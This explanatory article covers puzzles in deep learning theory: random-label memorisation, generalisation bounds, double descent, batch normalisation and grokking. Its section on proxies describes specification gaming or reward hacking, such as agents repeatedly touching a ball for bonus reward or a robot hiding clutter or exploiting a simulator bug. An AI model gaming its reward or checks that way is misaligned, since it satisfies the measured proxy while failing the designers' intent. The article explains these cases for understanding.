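# Unexplained performance leaps in deep learning, and agents that exploit games in unintended ways

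## How learned systems are trained, and three ways a success can be unexplained

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by adjusting them automatically until they perform well, instead of writing out the rules they follow. The programs are neural networks, and people now use them to classify images, play games, and write text and software. The engineering has mostly advanced faster than the theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede that practitioners still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily work. Some results have surprised the people who built the systems. Networks did well on new data when, by the standard account, they should have done badly, and game-playing programs won or scored in ways that nobody had intended. Some researchers see these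 results as signs of general intelligence, the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Others see a powerful search for high scores whose workings nobody can inspect.

### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function, f(x; θ). The input x might be the pixel values of a photograph, and the output a guess at what the photograph shows. The symbol θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the output for each input. The function consists of many simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights and constants are the parameters, and a large network has billions of them.

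Before training, the parameters are random and the outputs are useless. To improve them, the designer needs a number for how bad they are, which is the loss, L(θ). Under one common choice, squared loss, a network that outputs 0.7 where the right answer is 1 has a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 on that example, and L(θ) is the average over all the training examples. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists for every parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly, so moving each parameter a little in the opposite direction brings the loss down:

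θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here t counts the steps and η, the learning rate, sets their size. If a parameter is 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter is 2, and η is 0.01, the next value is 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48. Training updates all the parameters at once in this way, often millions of times. People choose the layout of the network, the data, the loss and settings such as the learning rate, but they don't choose the final values of the parameters.

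A program could reach a low loss on the training examples by storing them, so researchers hold back part of the data as a test set and compare the error on the two parts. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, calls the difference the generalisation gap. A network generalises when it performs well on data or situations it was not trained on. It overfits when it does much better on the training data than on the test data, and the classical diagnosis is that the model was too complex for the data it had.

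That diagnosis does not fit modern practice well. Many networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples and can fit the training data exactly. Many settings of the parameters then do equally well in training but can differ on other inputs. For example, the line y = x passes through the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and so does the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Both have zero training error, but at x = 4 the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one such solution rather than another, and it cannot be determined from the training error.

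A test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so a good test score doesn't show that a network will work on data from other sources. For example, a network can score well on held-back photographs from one camera and badly on photographs from another. Researchers call a difference between the conditions in training and in use a distribution shift.

### Reinforcement learning and self-play

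The training described so far is supervised: every example comes with a right answer. In reinforcement learning there is only a numerical reward, and the system improves by trial and error. The learner, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game. At each step t it receives the state sₜ (the current screen, say), takes an action aₜ, and gets a reward rₜ along with the next state. The rule by which it picks its actions is its policy, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is usually a neural network. Training changes the network's parameters so that the policy collects more reward over time. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of the discounted return:

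Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which makes the shorter route better. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

An agent that always repeated its best-known action would never find a better one, so most methods include some exploration. A simple version usually takes the action with the highest estimated return but occasionally takes a random one. Exploration is how an agent finds strategies that nobody showed it, including unwanted ones.

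Murphy distinguishes two meanings of generalisation. An agent may cope with unfamiliar states in the one environment it trained in, or with new environments, such as new game levels generated by a program. An agent that can do the first may still have overfitted to its training environment.

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the agent's environment. In self-play, the agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and training can run for millions of games without a human player. However, the agent only experiences the situations that arise against these copies, which may not include those that a very different opponent would create.

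Language models go through both kinds of training. In pretraining, the network receives a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and gradient descent adjusts it to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully selected set of data. Developers may use examples of good replies, or reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests.

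### Proxies and specification gaming

All these methods raise or lower a number. That number is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives two reasons why proxies are hard to avoid. The real goal may be too difficult to state precisely, as with a suitably polite tone of voice. Or success may be too rare to be the only thing rewarded, because an agent that never finishes the game by accident never receives a reward to learn from.

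The usual remedy for rare rewards is to reward intermediate steps as well, which is called reward shaping. This can backfire. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for contact with the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Shaping can be made safe in principle. Murphy cites a 1999 proof that a bonus does not change which policy is best if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any score for how promising a state looks, s is the old state and s′ is the new one. Without discounting, a step towards the ball earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and the step back loses the same amount, so going round in circles earns no net bonus. Designers often use bonuses that lack this form.

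Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, means doing well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. The term implies nothing about motive. Training favours whatever behaviour raises the reward, and the agent has access to the designer's wishes only through the reward and the environment.

Dharna and colleagues separate cases in which the reward is flawed from cases in which the environment is too loosely constrained. Their hypothetical household robot is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, and could earn that reward by stuffing everything into the wrong cupboards. This breaks no rule of the task as written, so the repair is to change the reward. If the robot instead trained in a simulated kitchen where a programming error let objects sink through the floor, it might learn to push the mugs through. Wanting a clear room would still be reasonable, but the simulator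 would allow something that a real kitchen would not, so the repair would be to fix the simulator. Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy, because reward and environment define the task together. For example, a penalty for missing mugs would also stop the robot from pushing them through the floor.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, attribute such behaviour to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. They conclude that a small error in the specification can matter more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed. They also place these loopholes on one spectrum with the inventive solutions that people admire, and say that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. Both come from the same search, and they differ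 in how well the specification matched what its author wanted.

### What "unexplained" can mean

When people call a result unexplained, they may mean that nobody predicted it, that nobody knows the mechanism behind it, or that nobody knows the conditions under which it holds. Evidence that fills one of these gaps in knowledge may not fill the others.

Of the three, prediction depends most on the observer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), an earlier collection of anecdotes, defines surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those rest on intuition, past experience or theory, and treats it as a fact about the experimenter's own experience. So it makes sense to ask who expected what, and why. A result that contradicts a worked-out theory is more informative than one that contradicts a hunch. Predictability also depends on the level of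 description. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), developers of language models can predict the overall loss of a larger model quite well and still fail to predict which skills it will have. Researchers call a skill emergent when smaller models lack it and it appears, seemingly suddenly, in larger ones.

The mechanism behind a success can be unknown even though, as Simon and colleagues point out, a researcher can record every weight, gradient and intermediate value in a network. The training procedure is also known, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first course often program it themselves. People still lack a description of the network at a useful level. According to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the network is fully transparent as mathematics, but it developed its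 algorithm during training, and nobody can tell from the numbers which algorithm that is. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network computes from its weights and internal activity.

A further question is how training arrived at those numbers rather than others. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call ignorance of this learning opacity, and distinguish it from prediction opacity, which is ignorance of what patterns the finished network encodes. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists similar distinctions by other philosophers, including Boge and Søgaard. Stein and Raidl suspect that some learning opacity is permanent. Slightly different starting weights can lead to a very different result, each update affects the next, and the whole path depends on the training data. Without these properties,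 the method would no longer learn as it does. Simon and colleagues also name complexity as the main obstacle, but they expect to find simple regularities underneath it, as physicists did in gases made of countless molecules. The disagreement is partly about what would count as an explanation, since a law for the average behaviour of networks could be correct without explaining why a particular network plays a particular move.

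The range of a success can also be unexplained. A builder may have watched a system succeed ten thousand times without knowing the conditions under which it would fail. Test error measures performance only under the conditions sampled in the test set. Some philosophers think this matters more than the hidden mechanism. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports Sullivan's view that scientific understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the real-world phenomenon it is supposed to represent, rather than by opacity itself.

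An invented example shows that a success can be unexplained in one of these ways but not another. A packing company trains a network to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones in photographs. It reaches 95 per cent accuracy, as expected from similar projects, but nobody knows what the network computes. Then an engineer works out that it averages the redness of the pixels in the middle of the picture. The mechanism is now known, but nobody knows whether the network will work in the company's second warehouse, where the lamps are different and nobody has measured how red a tomato looks under them. If the company had instead tested the network in both warehouses on every variety it sells, it would know where the network works but not how. And if the network had reached 99.9 per cent because all the ripe tomatoes lay on blue trays, the result would have been surprising even though the mechanism was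 trivial, and the network could no longer sort the tomatoes once the trays were gone.

### Two readings of a surprising success

Each of the two interpretations of such surprises can be stated as a claim about what happens when someone changes the task.

On the general-intelligence reading, the system succeeded because its ability extends well beyond the task it trained on. If so, its performance should largely hold up, or recover after a little new experience, when an experimenter changes the task but keeps its goal, for example by recolouring the screen, rearranging the level, rewording the question or bringing in an opponent with an unusual style.

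On the opaque-optimisation reading, training found parameters that score well on this objective under these conditions, but nobody can see how they do so, and the success is no reason to expect success on other objectives or under other conditions. Performance should then fall sharply whenever a change removes a regularity that the parameters depend on, even if a person would hardly notice the change. The failures should also look arbitrary to an observer, because they depend on the hidden regularity rather than the difficulty of the task.

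Some alterations do not distinguish between the two readings. If the training already covered the change, both readings predict success, and if the change would also defeat a competent person, failure is weak evidence. Retraining also makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose an agent wins through a bug and the designers repair it. If they retrain the agent from scratch and it finds another way to win, that is consistent with both readings, because the agent has searched again. Freezing the agent's parameters before repairing the bug is more informative, because it shows whether the agent switches to another approach or keeps repeating the old motions to no effect.

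The readings are also compatible. One concerns how far an ability extends, and the other concerns how it came about and how much of it people can see. An optimisation process that nobody understands could produce a broad ability, and a system could be robust to one kind of change and brittle to another. Dharna and colleagues argue that reward-driven training can produce knowledge that is new to humans and does more than interpolate between training examples. But originality does not settle which reading applies, because a strategy can be new to every expert in a game and still depend on the game's exact rules.

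## Image classifiers that can memorise random labels and still generalise

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained it on about 1.2 million labelled images. The winning entry's five best guesses missed the true category for 15.3 per cent of photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, or about 50 for every training image, and the theory of the time gave no reason to expect a network that large to do well on new photographs.

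### Generalisation bounds

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples, dealt with such questions mainly by proving generalisation bounds. A typical bound has the form

test error ≤ training error + complexity penalty

and holds with high probability, say 95 per cent, over the random choice of training examples. The penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows. It rises with the richness of the hypothesis class, the set of all functions that the model could compute under some setting of its parameters. The reasoning is that if a class can fit only a few patterns, and one of its members fits the data anyway, the fit is unlikely to be a coincidence.

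One measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class might be straight lines that divide a plane into a plus side and a minus side. Three points that are not all on one line have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and for each labelling there is a line that produces it. No set of four points has a line for each of its 16 labellings, so the VC dimension is 3.

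Rademacher complexity measures richness on the actual training inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Toss a coin to give each input a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function h in the class that agrees best with the tosses, and average over many rounds of tossing:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

If the class can match any sequence of tosses, R is 1. If its best member barely beats chance, R is close to 0.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the penalty for a class of VC dimension d is about √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, the penalty is 0.1, so the test error should be at most ten percentage points above the training error. For neural networks, d is at least roughly the number of parameters. AlexNet has 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training examples, which gives a penalty of at least about √(60 million/1.2 million), or 7. Since an error rate cannot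 exceed 1, this bound is true but useless, and theorists call it vacuous. A vacuous bound does not predict poor generalisation, but textbooks did. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes a standard one, which warns that a model with zero training error will typically generalise poorly.

By 2016 some theorists hoped to find a better measure of complexity, one that would show trained networks to be simple. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an April 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the mood back then as "cautious optimism". Its author, LawrenceC, was an undergraduate entering the field during that period.

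### The random-label experiments

The main experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) trained standard networks on standard image collections in which every label had been replaced with a random one. The training settings were unchanged. A picture of a frog might be labelled "truck", and nothing in the picture could help to predict that label.

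They trained networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 in 1,000 classes. For CIFAR10 they used reduced versions of AlexNet and of Inception, a later image network, along with two plain networks with one and three hidden layers. All of these networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. For ImageNet they used the full-sized Inception V3. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation (measures meant to prevent overfitting).

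| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (CIFAR10) | 85.75% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet (CIFAR10) | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers (CIFAR10) | 52.39% | 100% |
| One hidden layer (CIFAR10) | 50.51% | 99.34% |
| Inception V3 (ImageNet) | 59.80% | 95.20% |

The networks trained on random labels inevitably did no better than chance on test images. Memorising those labels was surprisingly easy, taking only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as learning the true ones, according to the figures in *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. When a reader asked what the older theories would have predicted, LawrenceC answered that the networks would have failed to fit the random labels or would have needed something like 100 times as many steps.

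Zhang and colleagues corrupted the images too. They shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, then shuffled each image differently, and finally replaced the images with random noise. The networks still fitted the training set. They fitted noise faster than real images with random labels, perhaps because random images differ more from one another than two photographs of frogs do. When the researchers instead randomised a growing share of the labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent, the chance level for ten classes. So a network could memorise the wrong labels and still learn something useful from the correct ones.

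They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 CIFAR10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, that is 102,352 weights, far fewer than any of the tested networks had. The construction orders the images along a line and gives each one a neuron that outputs zero for all earlier images. The weights can then be set in order, each correcting the output for its own image without changing the outputs for earlier ones.

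The experiment rules out explanations that ignore the labels, because only the labels changed. On random labels, the gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points, so any valid bound on the gap must be at least that large. A bound that ignores the labels is just as large for the true labels, which makes it far too loose to explain why the gap there was small. This argument rules out explanations based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. It also rules out those based on uniform stability, a worst-case measure of how much the learned function changes when one training example is replaced.

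*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it is not enough to say that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of the hypothesis class. If the functions that training can reach formed a simple class, the networks should have failed to fit the random labels, but they fitted them almost perfectly. Ease of training cannot be the reason for generalisation either, since training was easy with both true and random labels.

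Explicit regularisation was the other standard explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested weight decay, which penalises large weights, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR10, the small Inception network scored 89.05 per cent with both and 85.75 per cent with neither. On ImageNet they also used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Removing all three lowered accuracy by 18 points, from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, but chance on ImageNet is 0.1 per cent, so the network kept most of its ability to generalise. Regularisation did not reliably prevent memorising either. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels, though the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels under weight decay.

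Networks can learn something useful from images even when the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that trained first on CIFAR10 images with random labels and then on new images. The first stage sometimes helped with the second, because the network had picked up properties of the images themselves. In other cases it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised.

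### Bounds that grow as the error falls

The random-label results did not rule out generalisation bounds that depend on the particular network training produces. For instance, a network that has learned true labels might have smaller weights than one that has memorised random labels, or classify its training examples by a wider margin. Over the next three years, theorists produced many bounds of this kind. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds behave as the training set grows.

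They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until each network classified 99 per cent of its training examples by a fixed margin. With m training examples, test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, while the bounds they computed rose at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times the data therefore cut the error to about 37 per cent of its earlier value but made the bounds at least 4.8 times as large. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more examples to fit, and that movement counts as complexity in the bounds. The mismatch was worst when the networks trained on one example at a time, and smaller with larger batches.

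Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence, the method behind the bounds. It requires training and test error to be close for every function in a class at once, so that they must also be close for whichever one training picks. They built a simple example to show how this can fail. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the label and a very large number, D, that contain only random noise. A linear classifier takes one step of gradient descent. With the constants they chose, the informative coordinates contribute +4 towards the right answer on any input. On a training example, the noise coordinates contribute about +32 more, because the classifier has stored that example's noise. On a new example, the stored noise and the fresh noise are unrelated and nearly cancel. With 100 examples and D = 100,000, what remains is typically about 1 in either direction, too little to outweigh the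 +4, so the classifier generalises almost perfectly.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the stored noise contributes −32, the total is −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original, so a uniform bound has to cover it too. The bound must therefore allow for a gap of nearly 100 per cent, even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with tiny test error.

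Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in a real network. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden neurons to classify points by which of two spheres they were on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, even though its error on new random points kept falling as they added training data. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny distortions around the training examples. These distortions make the bound useless but hardly affect the test error.

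The proof covers only constructed examples and bounds on the gap in both directions, and it leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay. It might not apply to bounds in only one direction, but LawrenceC writes in *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* that later attempts at these have had little practical success.

### Double descent, and a case with exact formulas

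Classical theory also predicted that as a model grows, test error first falls, because the model can capture more of the pattern, and then rises, because it begins to fit the noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues drew attention to what they called double descent, in which test error can fall again as the model grows beyond the size needed to fit the training data exactly. This occurs in deep networks and in much simpler models, and Wilson traces the first report to Opper and colleagues in 1989. According to *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), researchers later constructed curves with any number of peaks.

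Linear regression shows how a second descent can arise. With more features than examples, the model is overparameterised, and the training method determines which exact fit it reaches. Suppose there is one example with features (1, 2) and target 5. The weights (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−5, 5) all fit it. Gradient descent from zero can only move along the direction of the example, so it arrives at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest norm, or length. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that gradient descent from zero reaches the smallest-norm solution for any number of examples. It therefore has an inductive bias towards small weights, even without a penalty on large ones.

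Hastie and colleagues worked out the resulting error for large samples in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). Let there be n examples and p features, all independent and equally variable, and let the true relation be linear. Write σ² for the variance of the noise in the targets and r² for the strength of the signal, the squared length of the true weights. The expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise in a new measurement, is

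σ² · (p/n)/(1 − p/n) when p < n

σ² · 1/(p/n − 1) + r² · (1 − n/p) when p > n

The terms with σ² come from fitting noise. The term with r² is the bias, the part of the signal that the fit misses. With 100 examples the formulas give:

| Features | Multiple of σ² from noise | Multiple of r² from bias | Error if σ² = 1 and r² = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 95 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| 105 | 20 | 0.05 | 20.2 |
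| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 4.6 |

With about 100 features, the model has just enough weights to fit every point, and they must take extreme values to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 features, the fit can spread the same noise over many more weights, so it barely affects new predictions. But 100 examples cover only 100 of the 1,000 directions in which the signal could lie, so the fit misses 90 per cent of the signal. Its error of 4.6 is barely better than the error of 5 from always predicting zero.

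The simple case explains the peak and shows how a model can fit noise without much harm, but it does not show that bigger models are better. The lowest error after the peak is about 3.5, at around 181 features, and the model with 50 features has a much lower error. A large model can do better if its extra features carry new information, or if most of the signal lies in a few directions, but neither condition holds for the table. The features are also fixed in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own. The peak is partly a result of using no regularisation. Hastie and colleagues found that ridge regression, which adds a well-chosen penalty on large weights, has a lower error than the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of features to examples.

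Zhang and colleagues used the minimum-norm method to fit the labels of all the MNIST training images exactly, and got a test error of only 1.2 per cent, or 0.6 per cent after a standard preprocessing step. That step also raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. If a smaller norm made solutions generalise better, the error should have gone up.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation worked, although its published explanation was probably wrong. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015. During training, a network processes examples in small batches. The method subtracts the batch average from each neuron's values, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Ioffe and Szegedy reported that an image classifier using the method reached the same accuracy as one without it in 14 times fewer training steps, and the method soon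 became standard.

Each layer of a network has to learn from inputs that keep changing, because the layers before it are learning too. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift, and argued that batch normalisation speeds up training by keeping each layer's inputs stable.

In 2018, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation helps by stabilising the inputs to each layer. They added random noise after the normalisation step, with an average and spread that changed at every training step, which made the later layers' inputs less stable than in a network with no normalisation. If stability were the reason for the benefit, the noise should have removed it, but the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation and clearly better than one without. They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly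 as the parameters change, so the gradient remains reliable over longer steps.

Practitioners didn't need to change anything, since the method worked as well as before. But for three years the standard explanation of one of the field's most widely used techniques had rested on an idea that a fairly simple experiment could refute. Batch normalisation doesn't explain why networks that can memorise random labels still generalise, either. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from their small Inception network, test accuracy fell by only three to four points, and the network could still memorise random labels.

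### How much is left to explain

Wilson thinks that theorists already had what they needed to explain this. On this view, their mistake was to measure the whole hypothesis class instead of looking at which of its members the learning method favours. A soft inductive bias rules nothing out but favours simple solutions among those that fit. Wilson's example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that grows with the power of x, such as Σ 2ʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. The line y = x and the cubic curve from the introduction, y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), pass through the same three points, but the line has a penalty of 2 and the curve has a penalty of 476. With this kind of penalty, the polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve and can still fit pure noise exactly. Wilson also reproduces the experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, a much older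 statistical method that is not a neural network.

A bound that suits this view gives each hypothesis h a prior weight P(h), fixed before anyone sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, for error rates,

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If simple hypotheses get more weight, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits needed to store the trained model. The bound no longer depends on the size of the hypothesis class or the number of parameters. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model that fits into 4,000 bits has a penalty of about 17 percentage points. A model that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes needs at least 166,000 bits for the labels alone, which puts the penalty above 100 percentage points. This bound therefore separates learning from memorising, which VC dimension and Rademacher complexity could not do.

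The best figure that Wilson cites comes from Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who used a related bound to guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR10. Researchers can calculate this bound only after training, and it covers only new images from the same source as the training set. It is also consistent with Nagarajan and Kolter's argument. In their linear example, a classifier with its noise weights set to zero also has a good bound, but they argue that a guarantee for the simplified classifier does not fully explain why the original one works. The same doubt applies to any network that must be heavily compressed to get a good bound.

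It is less clear why training ends in compressible solutions. Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training algorithm, which in linear models picks the solution with the smallest weights. Wilson thinks the algorithm matters little, and cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until some fit the training data. These networks generalised about as well as trained ones. If Wilson is right, the reason may just be that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible parameters than complicated ones. Larger networks may strengthen this effect, but Wilson says it is an open question why they would.

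Simon and colleagues want a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", that would predict the average behaviour of coarse quantities during training rather than guarantee a worst case. One such quantity is sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current parameters. In a direction with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01 and λ is 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the lowest point but ends closer to it. If λ is 250, the factor is −1.5, and each overshoot is larger than the last. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, which is 200 in this example. When networks train on all their data at once, their sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists can now explain fairly precisely why it stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

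The theory has also helped engineers choose learning rates. The best rate normally changes with a network's width, and finding it for a large network takes a lot of computation. A method derived from the study of infinitely wide networks rescales the settings so that the best rate stays nearly the same as width changes, which lets engineers search for it on a small model. For networks simplified until they are linear in their parameters, theory can also predict the test error. But these networks don't learn features of their own, and Simon and colleagues concede that the predictions often overestimate how much data a real network needs. They also say that no theory can yet reliably predict, from the data and the design of a network, how fast its loss will fall as it grows.

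LawrenceC found this disappointing. *Quick Paper Review*, also on LessWrong, calls learning mechanics "far less ambitious" than attempts to work out what particular networks compute. It says the one notable practical result is the scaling of learning rates, which a simple toy model or trial and error would have been enough to find. In a comment under the essay on the random-label experiments, LawrenceC went further and called the lowered ambition uninteresting.

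Within days, LawrenceC partly retracted the earlier criticism of deep learning theory in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After reading more of the work on infinitely wide networks, LawrenceC accepted that it forms a tradition with cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice. But LawrenceC still thinks none of that work answers the puzzles raised by the random labels and by the bounds that grow with more data, because it deals with different questions.

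## Grokking: small networks that generalise long after memorising

Some small networks fit their training examples early on but for a long while do little better than chance on other examples. Their test accuracy then climbs to nearly 100 per cent, although nobody has changed the data or the settings. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described and named this effect. Image classifiers, by contrast, usually improve on new photographs while they are still fitting the training set, which makes it hard to tell learning apart from memorising.

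### Filling in the blanks of a table

Power and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic with remainders. In addition modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 = 13, because 110 leaves a remainder of 13 after division by 97. The possible sums form a table with 97 rows and 97 columns. The network trains on a random part of the table and has to fill in the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

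Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries. It was a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with about 400,000 parameters, or 86 for each training example. It got nearly all the training examples right in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy, measured on the other half of the table, improved very little before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to catch up. Test loss rose for most of the first 100,000 steps and then fell again, a kind of double descent over training time. Practitioners often stop training when test loss begins to rise, and doing so here would have ended the run before the network generalised.

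Power and colleagues chose the settings of that run to show how late generalisation can begin. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In a similar task, combining permutations of five objects, networks trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table needed 40 to 50 per cent more steps to generalise for each percentage point of the table removed. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, more than halved the data needed, compared with most other adjustments to training. The networks failed to generalise on some rules, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which they only memorised even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

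### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It grokked after about 10,000 steps.

The network treats numbers as angles. Addition modulo 113 is like moving the hand of a clock with 113 hours, where a full turn leads back to the start. If one hour corresponds to the angle w = 2πk/113, for some whole number k called the frequency, the calculation goes as follows:

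1. The embedding, a list of numbers that the network stores for each input symbol, supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the input a, and the same for b.
2. The attention layer, which brings together information from different positions in the input, and the 512 neurons after it combine these values into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

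3. The output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. The network does this for five frequencies at once and adds up the scores.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens only when c is the remainder of a + b.

The sum 3 + 6 modulo 7 is small enough to do by hand. With k = 1, one hour is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees. The number 3 becomes 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43. The number 6 becomes 308.6 degrees, with cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. The cosine of the total is (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the sine is (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97. The angle with this cosine and sine is 102.9 degrees, or two hours, so the answer is 2. The table gives the score of every candidate for three frequencies.

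| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the closest wrong answers score 0.62. Modulo 113, they would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. The closest wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding the scores across frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

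Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embedding, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores.

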